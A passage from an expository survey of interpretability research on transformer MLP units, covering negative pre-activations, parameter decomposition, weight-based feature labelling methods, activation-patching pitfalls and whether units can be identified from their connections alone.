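In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran ablations to test whether the slightly negative range matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they picked the 1 per cent of units in each layer whose gate sums were distributed least like a bell curve. They set the negative sums in these units to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. The models became much worse at preferring grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones.

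Kong and colleagues had to alter 20 to 50 per cent of the least unusual units, depending on the model, to do the same damage to overall prediction. This left grammar largely intact, but it raised Llama's error rate on eight tests of reasoning and comprehension by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the small, unusual group. The negative range is therefore not just a side effect of a smooth function, at least in the unusual units. A description based only on their highest activations would omit the behaviour that grammar depends on. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows examples separately for each of the four combinations of positive or negative gate and linear input, because some units behave quite differently in each.

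### Writing against one's own input

Models without gates look different. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained such models with up to 405 million parameters. They compared each unit's output vector with the direction in the residual stream that most raises the unit's activation, averaged over many inputs. In the largest models, 83 per cent of units wrote against the direction that activated them, as did 98.5 per cent of the most strongly coupled units. Before training, half of units did, as expected by chance.

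A label such as "adds what it detects" is wrong for most units in these models if they partly cancel what triggered them. The contribution of such a unit depends on later units. Oh and colleagues estimate that seven units in ten barely affect the scores of the next token directly, and that units in later layers take their output as input instead. Only about one unit in 12 directly changed those scores by more than a modest amount, and most of these were in the last quarter of the network. Vocabulary projection would describe those units well but miss most of what the others do.

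Oh and colleagues also tested whether training had matched each output vector to its unit. They shuffled the output vectors among the units of a layer partway through training, then continued training. The output vectors gradually turned to suit their new units, while the units' reading directions hardly changed. When the shuffle came early, the model's overall performance recovered before the vectors were halfway through this change, so a different pairing can work just as well. Still, each output vector belongs with a particular reading direction, and listing the two separately would lose that pairing. It is unknown why most units end up opposing their own triggers.

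These results shouldn't be assumed to apply to gated models, where Gerstner and Schütze found mostly enrichment in the early-middle layers. They had already noticed that depletion occurs mainly in early layers in GPT-2 and in late layers in gated models.

### Features of the activations or features of the network

Because single units can be ambiguous, sparse autoencoders look for better features in the activations of a whole layer. Some interpretability researchers object that a method that uses only one layer's activations is likely to find features of the activations rather than features the network uses. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, similarly argues that such methods reveal more about the dataset than about the computation.

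Activations can contain patterns that the network doesn't use. For example, a network might take two numbers, x and y, and add them. If y always equals x² in its data, the inputs all lie on a parabola, and a sparse autoencoder could learn a separate feature for each short segment of it. But the parabola comes from the data, and the network's addition doesn't depend on it. The network would add 3 and 5, a pair that is off the parabola, just as well as 3 and 9.

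A method can also divide up real information in the wrong way. Suppose a layer encodes colour in one number, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape in another, +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. A red square is then (1, 1). Training an autoencoder to keep as few features active as possible favours four features, one for each combination, because each input then activates one feature instead of two. Yet a later unit with weights of (1, 0) responds to red things of either shape. In another network, a later unit might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which outputs 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three combinations. The layer's activations are the same in both networks, so they aren't enough to determine whether a network uses "red" or "red square" as a feature.

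In the squaring example, the three activations form a three-dimensional space, but the later unit uses only one direction in it, (1, 2, 2). Everything else is a by-product of the calculation. These by-products make a layer harder to interpret when many such computations share it. A layer of 40,000 units might compute 80,000 functions, each with the help of ten units, so that every unit takes part in 20 functions on average. Each function then has its own ten-dimensional space, which overlaps with others, and perhaps only one direction in each space matters later. A method that looks for structure in the activations would probably find many of the by-products. They could even look interpretable, since they are active when the network is working on a particular function, but their labels would fit only partly and their connections to the next layer would seem very hard to make sense of.

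Nobody has shown that real networks are mostly like this, and proponents of the argument concede that it does not prove the usual methods must fail. Researchers can also test a feature by changing it and watching the output, which would show that the segments of the parabola are irrelevant. The test is less good at detecting a wrong division into features, because suppressing "red square" would change how the network treats red squares even if it handled colour and shape separately.

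Critics reply that a different division need not be a mistake. If an autoencoder has found "red square" and "red circle", one can add up their effects on later units to recover the effect of "red". They argue that a network does not use human concepts, so the researcher's task is translation, and that different levels of description can be useful for different purposes. In their view, finding out that a layer distinguishes red squares at all would already be a great deal. The counter-argument is that the same defence would apply to the units' raw activations. These also contain all the information, and one could recover "red" from them by studying what later layers do, but the whole difficulty is working out which combinations matter.

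Another reply is that studying the computation may show which distinctions a network makes, but we need data to find out what it is distinguishing. A researcher could know every weight of a network that separates A from B and still not know whether it was safe to use, because that depends on what A and B are. The smoke-and-rain unit had the same problem.

### Dividing up the weights instead

Researchers who argue against studying activations in isolation have proposed parameter decomposition, which starts from a network's weights and splits them into pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the pieces add up to the original weights, that the network need as few of them as possible on any one input, and that each piece be as simple as possible. In the squaring network, the outgoing weights would form a single piece that reads along the direction (1, 2, 2), which the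 activations did not reveal.

Until 2026 the method had worked mainly on toy examples. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a new version to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix and, much like a unit, reads along one direction and writes along another, but it may span many units or several attention heads. A separate network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token.

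The new version has a stricter rule for which pieces count as unnecessary. They do only if they can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. Without this rule, the method could produce a separate piece for every input in the dataset, each of which reproduces the right output when used alone. Those pieces would form a lookup table and wouldn't explain how the model works. Pairs of pieces that cancel each other, like the two opposed copies of the whiskers-and-beak unit described earlier, also fail the test, because removing only one would change the output even though removing both would not.

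Checking every combination is impossible, so during training an adversary searches for the most damaging ones. The researchers' summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that this search turned out to be important for finding the pieces that really matter, and that it casts some doubt on the circuits other methods have found.

Decomposing the 24 matrices produced about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Many were easy to interpret. Two pieces in an attention layer, for example, together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". With all the pieces in place, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 82 per cent of its training compute. With only the pieces judged necessary, its performance was equivalent to 8 to 12 per cent of that compute. This is similar to the 10 per cent that a very large autoencoder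 for just one layer of GPT-4 had reached by the same measure.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their pieces with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a layer's computation using features that are rarely active. When each method used its standard training, theirs lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but it no longer had a clear advantage when the training objectives were matched.

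Bushnaq and colleagues then used one piece to edit the model by hand. The piece was active where the model was about to complete an emoticon, for example after a colon, and they changed its output so that the model predicted the letter "o". They compared this edit with a small add-on trained to produce the same change. With ten training examples, the add-on disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, in which few pieces seemed to be involved.

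Bushnaq and colleagues achieved only part of the robustness they were aiming for. When the adversary took 20 steps to search for a harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, and the output had changed beyond recognition. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, or even desirable, but they have no settled view of how much is enough. Some pieces also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the reading was positive and the other when it was negative, so polysemantic parts remain. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a participant who explains the method expects it to have trouble separating circuits that are all in use at every token.

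Another problem is that some weights may do nothing useful. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread traces how a one-layer model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". Researchers can calculate exactly how much each route through the model adds to the prediction, but it remains unclear which weights improve predictions in some contexts and which are noise that training did not remove.

It is also uncertain whether the method works in larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) points out that a weight matrix can usually be divided in many ways. For example, a matrix that passes on two numbers unchanged could be divided into one piece that copies the first number and one that copies the second. It could also be divided into one piece that sends the average of the numbers to both outputs and one that sends half their difference, with opposite signs for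 the two outputs. For the numbers 4 and 2, these pieces contribute (3, 3) and (1, −1), which add up to (4, 2). If only one number is ever active at a time, the copying division needs one piece per input and the averaging division needs two, but whether this is the case depends on the activations, not the matrix.

Bushnaq and colleagues use data to choose between such divisions, but they judge the pieces mainly by their effect on the model's final output. Cao and colleagues train their pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, and tie each piece to a feature of the residual stream. To compare the methods, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four passages in which one piece was active and a fifth from a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. For a matrix in Gemma-2 2B, the score was 62 per cent with their method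 and 20 per cent with that of Bushnaq and colleagues; for one in Qwen-3 8B, the scores were 57 and 22 per cent.

Cao and colleagues also deleted the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much this changed other features. On Qwen, deleting their pieces was 6.7 times as well targeted as deleting random ones, while deleting pieces from the earlier method was no better targeted than random deletion. The comparison covers only one matrix in each model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole network at once. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unnecessary ones be removable in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Their pieces are easier to label and to edit with, but their method has less protection against describing the activations instead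 of the computation, which is the error parameter decomposition was meant to avoid.

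## Interpreting a unit through its connections

A language model's weights don't come with labels, but its inputs and outputs correspond to known tokens. Each token has one vector in the embedding and one in the unembedding. Researchers can therefore compare a unit's incoming weights with the vectors that enter the model, and its outgoing weights with the vectors that produce the final scores. They can also use units they have already interpreted to interpret the units connected to them. For example, if an early unit responds to the word "all", a later unit that gets most of its input from that unit probably does too.

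If a network's inputs and outputs are unlabeled, a reader can find structure in its weights and still get the meaning wrong. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as plain text, without class names or any way to run them. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Claude found that the classifier's outputs fell into two groups, and named the classes correctly. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. Claude found the two groups in their new places but still named the classes in the dataset's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. In a network for satellite photographs, it correctly linked a green feature to one output but called that output "frog", when it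 stood for trees. Most of these were single runs, and Claude had no calculator, so the limit may not be firm. But to work out from the renumbered weights which group was the vehicles, Claude would have had to trace them all the way back to the pixels.

### Passing labels from layer to layer

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated this kind of reading in a method called WeightLens. They applied it to the features of transcoders. Each feature has an input vector and an output vector, as a unit does, and an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is a product of two parts:

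contribution = (earlier feature's activation) × (earlier feature's output vector · later feature's input vector)

The earlier feature's activation depends on the text, while the dot product is a fixed connection strength that anyone with the weights can calculate. Suppose the earlier feature writes (2, 0, 1) and the later one reads along (1, 1, 0). The connection strength is 2×1 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 2. If the earlier feature's activation is 3, it contributes 6 to the later feature's input, but when it is inactive it contributes nothing, however strong the connection.

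Because of superposition, features share directions in the stream, so many connections are accidental. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore keep only outliers. They compare a feature's input vector with every token's embedding and pick the tokens whose scores lie at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model. They do the same for connections from earlier features, with a threshold of 3, and add the tokens that already describe those features to the candidates. Then they run each candidate token through the model on its own and discard it if the feature stays inactive. They work through the layers in order, so the descriptions they reuse for later features have already passed this test.

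Two features in Gemma-2 2B that respond to forms of the word "all" show why inheritance from earlier features matters. The one in layer 18 has strong direct connections to "all", "All" and "ALL". The one in layer 20 has its strongest direct connections to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But it also has an extremely strong connection from the layer-18 feature, and this connection gives the right label. On the text "The team completed all", the layer-18 feature was one of the two largest contributors to the layer-20 feature.

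The forward pass also removes false connections. One feature in layer 21 responds to insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but one of its strongest connections is to a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Someone looking only at the weights could not tell that connection from a real one.

WeightLens found at least one validated token for 58.8 per cent of the features in GPT-2, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2 1B. On samples of about 250 features per layer, its descriptions did as well as or better than descriptions from activating text at helping a language model write new sentences that activate the feature, and at picking out text on which the feature is more active than usual. They did worse at covering everything that activates the feature. Descriptions from activating text also scored poorly on features for which WeightLens found no validated token.

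Most of the failures involve context. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma activates in Python code that draws plots. An earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but neither word activates the layer 3 feature outside such code, so the validation step discards both. The token that passes is "receptor". The feature does activate on "receptor", but someone who read only that label would not guess that it activates in plotting code. Few features in Gemma's layer 12 have any validated token, because most respond only to very specific patterns spread over several words.

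### Following the causes of one activation

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a companion method, CircuitLens, which starts from real text in which a feature is active. They calculate how much each earlier word contributed to the activation through each attention head. They then keep the words with unusually large contributions, hide the rest, and ask a language model to describe the feature.

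One feature in layer 12 of Gemma activates on words that seem to have little in common. Hiding the other words showed that the words contributing to its activation were ones such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter", or earlier mentions of the same thing. The feature responds to references to something the text has already introduced. A list of the words it activates on would not have made this clear, because they share a relation to earlier words.

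CircuitLens can also trace how a feature affects the words the model writes next. One feature in layer 21 activates on the word "on" and certain verbs, such as "identified" in a sentence about research methods, but it mainly helps produce phrases like "the basis of" and "based on", sometimes several words later. The feature for business competition that promotes words about war has the same kind of mismatch between what activates it and what it promotes, but here the researchers traced the mismatch in ordinary text, without forcing the feature to a chosen value.

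To deal with polysemantic features, the researchers group the passages that activate a feature by what caused the activation instead of by topic. For each passage, they list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most. They measure the similarity of two lists by dividing the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries across both. If one passage has contributors A, B and C and another has B, C and D, they share two of four, a similarity of 0.5. Passages with similar lists form a cluster, and each cluster gets its own description. Features in Gemma's first layer averaged 1.05 clusters, while those in layer 7 averaged 4.5. The number of clusters depends on the settings, so some may be variants of a single mechanism.

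With 24 million tokens of text, CircuitLens produced descriptions that were competitive with, and sometimes better than, those a standard method produced from 2.3 billion. It did better still with the larger dataset, so the amount of data still matters. The calculation takes each attention pattern as given. It can show that a feature activated because a head brought information from the word "former", but not why the head attended to that word. For both methods, as for the standard ones, forcing a feature on rarely changed the model's text in the way the description implied. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy between features.

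### Splitting one unit's weights

Transcoder features already separate much of what single units mix together. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) instead try to separate the mixture within a single unit's weights. Their method, ROTATE, needs no text and does not run the model.

It relies on the shape of a vector's vocabulary projection. A vector that stands for one clear concept tends to give a few tokens extreme scores and leave all the others near the average. Kurtosis measures this:

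kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Suppose one of ten tokens scores 10 and the rest score 0. The mean is 1, the standard deviation is 3 and the kurtosis is about 5.1. If five tokens score 3 and five score −3, the standard deviation is still 3 but the kurtosis is −2. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. Avrahamy and colleagues checked the idea on units that earlier researchers had found to promote a single concept. The median such unit had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random units from the same layers in Llama-2 7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo 7B.

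ROTATE takes a unit's weight vector w and turns it into a new vector v of the same length, which it adjusts step by step to minimise

loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards a few extreme scores, the rest penalises turning too far from the original weights, and λ sets the balance. The result is called a vocabulary channel. The method then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again for a different channel. Without masking, repeated searches found much the same channel. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds for each weight vector.

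The channels bring up tokens that an ordinary vocabulary projection would not show. In a sample of 20 units from Gemma-2 2B, 97 per cent of the channels' top tokens were outside the unit's own top 200, and their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000. The method may therefore be informative, but with so many tokens to choose from, a search for extreme scores might also find groups of related words that exist in the unembedding anyway and have little to do with the unit. Searches from different random starts found similar channels, but stable groups in the unembedding would produce the same result, so only tests on the running model can show whether the channels reflect the unit.

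Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channel descriptions for faithfulness and completeness. For faithfulness, a language model wrote 40 texts that fitted a channel's description and 40 that did not, and the channel passed if the unit was significantly more active on the fitting texts. For completeness, they took texts that strongly activated the unit, matched each to the channel that responded to it most, and asked a language model to pick that channel's description out of five. As a baseline, they used the sparse autoencoder features closest to the unit's weights. Each table cell lists the faithfulness result, then the completeness result.

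| Model and layer | ROTATE | Best autoencoder baseline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 / 0.49 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.42 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.37 / 0.49 | 0.24 / 0.20 |

The researchers chose these layers because comparing weights with tokens makes most sense there. Gemma uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so even an early layer's weights can be compared naturally with the vocabulary. Llama uses two different matrices, and its residual stream resembles the unembedding only in the middle and late layers. When the researchers also tested Llama's layers 4 and 8, faithfulness was 0.50 and 0.49, so the 0.71 comes from the method's best layer and is not typical. The baseline is also somewhat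 makeshift, because those autoencoders were not designed to decompose a unit's weights. ROTATE finds its channels without any text, but the descriptions in these tests also drew on activating examples.

To test whether a channel does anything, Avrahamy and colleagues removed it from the weights. On the input side, this brought the unit's activation close to zero on texts matched to that channel and left it nearly unchanged on texts matched to other channels. The drop follows from the set-up, since the matched texts were by definition those the channel responded to most, so the near-normal activation on the other texts is more informative. On the output side, the researchers inserted the unit's output vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat what it is given, and counted the channel's tokens in the replies. Removing the channel cut their frequency by 87 to 90 per cent, while removing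 a different channel raised it by 14 to 24 per cent on average, with wide variation. This shows that the channels are separate parts of what the model can decode from the vector, but not how much each part matters when the unit activates in ordinary text.

The channels can also be combined into a description of the whole unit. For 150 Llama units, a language model judged which of two descriptions better explained why a unit had activated on a given text. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE's descriptions won 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons against a pipeline that generates many descriptions from top-activating examples and keeps the best. On the 100 strongest texts, ROTATE's descriptions nearly tied with those from a simpler baseline that combined activating texts with vocabulary projection. They did better than this baseline at weaker activations, where descriptions based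 on the strongest examples would be expected to fall short.

Because ROTATE treats the gate and the linear input of a gated unit separately, it can explain why one unit responds in two opposite ways. Unit 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma activates positively on technical text about negative and positive values, and negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". The gate vector has a channel for "negative" and another for "until", so the gate opens for both. The linear input is +1.76 on one technical text and −2.25 on one "until" text, which results in activations of +2.76 and −4.53. A catalogue of the highest activations would include only the technical text.

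All of this assumes that a unit's role relates to particular tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover units such as the entropy neurons, which write along directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

### When single units are good enough

Some researchers think units can be useful without first being decomposed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested how many units a model needs for a simple grammatical task, choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". The experimenters ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated contribution to the choice. They then set all but the top units to their average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also disabled only the top units to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 units came close to passing both tests, in a model with 14,336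 units per layer, and sparse autoencoder features did no better.

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because the units compared with them were the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, after multiplication by the outgoing weights. Those coordinates have no privileged status, for the reason Elhage and colleagues gave, whereas the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately. Switching from output coordinates to activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and estimating contributions more accurately closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

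The experimenters also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace contained 257 units. They hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including units for Texas, units for capitals in general and units that promote "Austin". Suppressing the Texas units made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering each of the other groups also changed the answer in a way that fit its descriptions, except for the group labelled "state", which did not change the top answer even though its descriptions had looked as convincing as the others'. The hand-picking makes the circuit look tidier than it is, and the experimenters say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

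The best-known case for single units comes from image models. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) examines units in several vision models that respond to curves of particular orientations and radii. Such a unit could be built from edge detectors, with positive weights from those placed along an arc and tuned to its angle at each point, and negative weights from those at conflicting angles. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) uses the weights of one of these models, InceptionV1, to explain how it detects curves, then reconstructs the method as an artificial network that people can follow. This is a demanding check, because a network based on a misreading of the weights should fail to detect curves. The inputs that activate these units and the computation their weights perform therefore both support calling them curve detectors.

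Curve detectors are a favourable case because they lie only a few layers from the pixels and the edge detectors that feed them already had reliable labels. Researchers also knew of similar cells in animals, so they had a good idea of what to look for. Units can be interpreted without that prior knowledge, though. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in one layer of the same network that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which nobody had expected. These examples were selected because they are clear, and other units are harder to interpret alone. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found that at least some units that had resisted interpretation combine with others to represent interpretable features.

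### Causal checks and a patching illusion

The strength of a connection suggests what a unit does, and an intervention can test this. In activation patching, researchers store the activation of part of a model on one input and insert it while the model runs on another. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of storing an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the patched part seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

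A feature may lie along a direction across many units, so researchers also patch a single direction, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. They often find the direction by training, as in distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction until patching along it gives the desired answer. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction found this way can give a convincing result even in a part of the network that does not perform the task.

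Their simplest example is a network that copies a number through three hidden units. The input x produces the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first activation, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit carries the number but doesn't affect the output, the second would affect the output but is always zero, and only the third passes the number to the output. The table shows the results of running the network on 1 with activations patched in from a run on 5.

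| What is patched | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Equal mix of units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patched direction is (1, 1, 0). The activations of units 1 and 2 add up to 5 in one run and 1 in the other, so the patch adds 2 to each. This gives unit 2 an activation of 2, which no input can produce, and the output changes to 5, as it does when unit 3 is patched. Judging by the output alone, the direction (1, 1, 0) appears to carry the number through the network. Patching the units one at a time would have given the right answer.

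Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the model must continue the sentence after "John gave a bottle of milk to". It scores "Mary" above "John", using information about which name came first. Through training, the researchers found a direction in the activations of one feed-forward layer that seemed to carry this information. Patching along it from a sentence with the names reversed cut the right name's lead by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the inactive part of the direction, which the layer's outgoing weights map to zero, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Patching the whole layer increased the lead by 8 per cent. They could even find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A direction in the residual stream worked much better, reducing the lead by 140.7 per cent, which reversed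 it, and by 127.5 per cent with the inactive part removed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They apply the test of removing the part that has no effect on the output to unit 3 of the small network, which everyone agrees produces the output. The direction (0, −1, 2) also has no effect on the output, because the outgoing weights are (0, 2, 1) and 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. Unit 3 lies partly along this direction, and without that part, patching unit 3 changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore wrongly reject unit 3. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so in this network the test ranks that direction above unit 3.

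Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer changed the model's choice of name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. They see this as a failure to find any structure. In their view, activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, and a well-supported case of the effect would be an interesting discovery about the network. Their criticism of the test is sound, but the main difficulty remains, because a patch along (1, 1, 0) gives the right output in a way that the unpatched network never does.

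The effect of patching a direction can also be compared, without such a test, with the effect of patching everything at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching directions at right angles to one another add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the small network, patching along (1, 1, 0) adds 4 to the output, patching along (1, −1, 0) subtracts 4, and patching unit 3 adds 4. The total is 4, the same as the effect of patching all three units. A trained direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state if the rest of the state has the opposite effect, and training that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions.

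Patching a trained direction can change a model's answer more than patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how far each patch moved the answer, as a share of the effect of replacing the whole input. At one word of a film review, in layer 10 of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state had an effect of 10 per cent, while patching a trained direction had an effect of 86 per cent. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when they held the model's attention patterns fixed, so the patch had worked mainly by changing where later layers attended. In a second sentence, a trained direction had an effect of 49 per cent at a place where patching the whole state had no measurable effect. Changing only the training objective removed most of the excess over the whole-state patch.

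Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside that of any trained direction. If only the trained direction has an effect at some place, they recommend not treating that place as one the network uses. This comparison would have revealed the problem with the feed-forward direction in GPT-2, where patching the whole layer had almost no effect, and that effect was the opposite of the intended one, but not the problem with (1, 1, 0), whose effect equals that of the whole state. In the residual stream, patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, while patching the whole stream reduced it by 123.6 per cent. Such an excess is a reason to doubt the size of the direction's effect, but does not by itself show that the direction is wrong.

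### What each use of a label requires

How much of this evidence a label needs depends on how the label will be used. To predict something on familiar data, the unit's activation only has to correlate with that thing. The unit that Dravid and colleagues used to identify JavaScript would sort code just as well if no other part of the model used its activation. The label should still be tested on new examples of the same kind, and again whenever the kind of data changes, because a unit that seems to detect snow in holiday photographs may be detecting bright ground.

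To explain a model's answer in terms of a unit, one needs evidence that the model used that unit, at values the unit takes on ordinary text. Strong connections are a good source of hypotheses but are not sufficient evidence, since the FAQ connection to the insect feature was also strong. Ablating the unit, or patching in its value from another natural input, tests the hypothesis directly. Other units may compensate, so if the effect is weak, the test should be repeated with likely substitutes also disabled. A label that passes on one prompt explains the model's answer only for that prompt, and needs testing on others before anyone generalises it.

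Editing a model also requires evidence that the change affects later layers, but not evidence of how the model worked before the edit. Makelov and colleagues took pairs of facts that the large version of GPT-2 could recall, such as the locations of two landmarks, and trained directions along which patching made the model recall one fact in place of the other. This worked even in feed-forward layers where patching the whole layer did almost nothing. For each patch along a trained direction, they could construct a small permanent change to the layer's outgoing weights that had the same effect. This may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues had earlier found that one can edit a fact in layers that do not appear to store it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored the fact. Because a weight change applies to every token the model processes, the edit also has to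 be tested on text unrelated to the fact.

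## Whether the pattern of connections alone can identify a unit

The successful readings so far all started from something with a known label, such as a token or an edge detector. A stricter test is to remove every label, shuffle the units of a trained network, and try to work out what each unit represents from the strengths of their connections alone.

Identifying a unit from its connections alone is somewhat like reading an underground railway map with the station names removed. Someone who knows the city can find the one interchange where five lines meet and identify other stations by counting stops from there. But even they could not tell apart two stations at the ends of identical branch lines. Someone who has never seen a map of the city could describe the pattern in detail but could not name any of the stations.

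### Shuffled digit classifiers

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, ran such a test on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A question about consciousness motivated the work. The same stored bits can mean different things to different programs, but a brain state that is an experience of a red square cannot just as well be an experience of a green triangle. Lässig argues that if brain states alone determine experience, they must also determine what they represent, without an outside decoder. Readers can assess the experiments without accepting this argument.

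Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation as

H(I|R)

where R is the representation and I its possible interpretations. H is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the interpretation that remains after someone has examined the representation. If a unit could equally well stand for any of ten digits, the ambiguity is log₂10, or 3.32 bits. With two equally likely digits left it is 1 bit, and with only one it is zero.

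Each network had 784 input units, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, then two hidden layers of 50 units and ten output units, one for each digit. Lässig trained 1,000 networks with ordinary backpropagation and another 1,000 with dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the hidden units at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. A further 1,000 kept their random starting weights. The two trained groups recognised digits almost equally well.

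Lässig calculated the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every pair of output units, which gives a ten-by-ten table. Shuffling the units rearranges the rows and columns but doesn't change how similar any two units are. To recover the units' labels, Lässig averaged the tables of five networks whose output order was known. A program then tried all 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of a test network's units and chose the one whose table was closest to this average.

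To illustrate the matching with three digits, suppose the reference similarity is 0.4 between "3" and "8", −0.2 between "3" and "1", and 0.1 between "8" and "1". In the test network, the similarity is −0.15 between units A and B, 0.12 between A and C, and 0.38 between B and C. Matching A to "1", B to "3" and C to "8" puts every entry within 0.05 of the reference, and the distance between the tables (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 0.08. The next best of the six possible assignments has a distance of 0.56.

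Lässig also tried a learned decoder, a small transformer that received a shuffled table and had to identify one of the units. Lässig trained it on 800 networks and tested it on 200 others.

| Training | Correct names, matching | Correct names, learned decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% |
| Standard | 38% | 25% |
| Dropout | 100% | 75% |

Guessing which digit an output unit represents would be right 10 per cent of the time. In a network trained with dropout, the true ordering of the units was clearly closer to the reference than any other. In a network with standard training, many wrong orderings came almost as close. By Lässig's measure, the ambiguity is zero for the dropout-trained networks, but as much as 2.9 of the original 3.32 bits may remain for those with standard training. Two networks can therefore do a task equally well and differ greatly in how well their units can be identified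 from their connections. Lässig tentatively suggests that dropout forces output units for similar digits to draw on the same hidden units, so their weights become alike in a consistent way.

Identifying the unit depends on the whole table of similarities. The decoder's accuracy fell substantially when it received only the target unit's own similarities to the other nine. For example, two digits might each have one close neighbour and differ only in which other digits that neighbour resembles.

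Matching also fails when the pattern is symmetric. Lässig repeated it with subsets of the output units, and with two units it was right half the time, which is chance. A is as similar to B as B is to A, so swapping them leaves the table of similarities unchanged. Larger patterns can have the same problem. If A and B have a similarity of 0.5, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to C, then C is identifiable but A and B are interchangeable. Lässig found that performance relative to chance rose steadily from two units to ten. Part of that rise is automatic, because perfect accuracy is only twice chance with two units but ten times chance with ten. But more units also have more relations between them, which makes symmetry less likely.

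### Finding an input unit's place in the image

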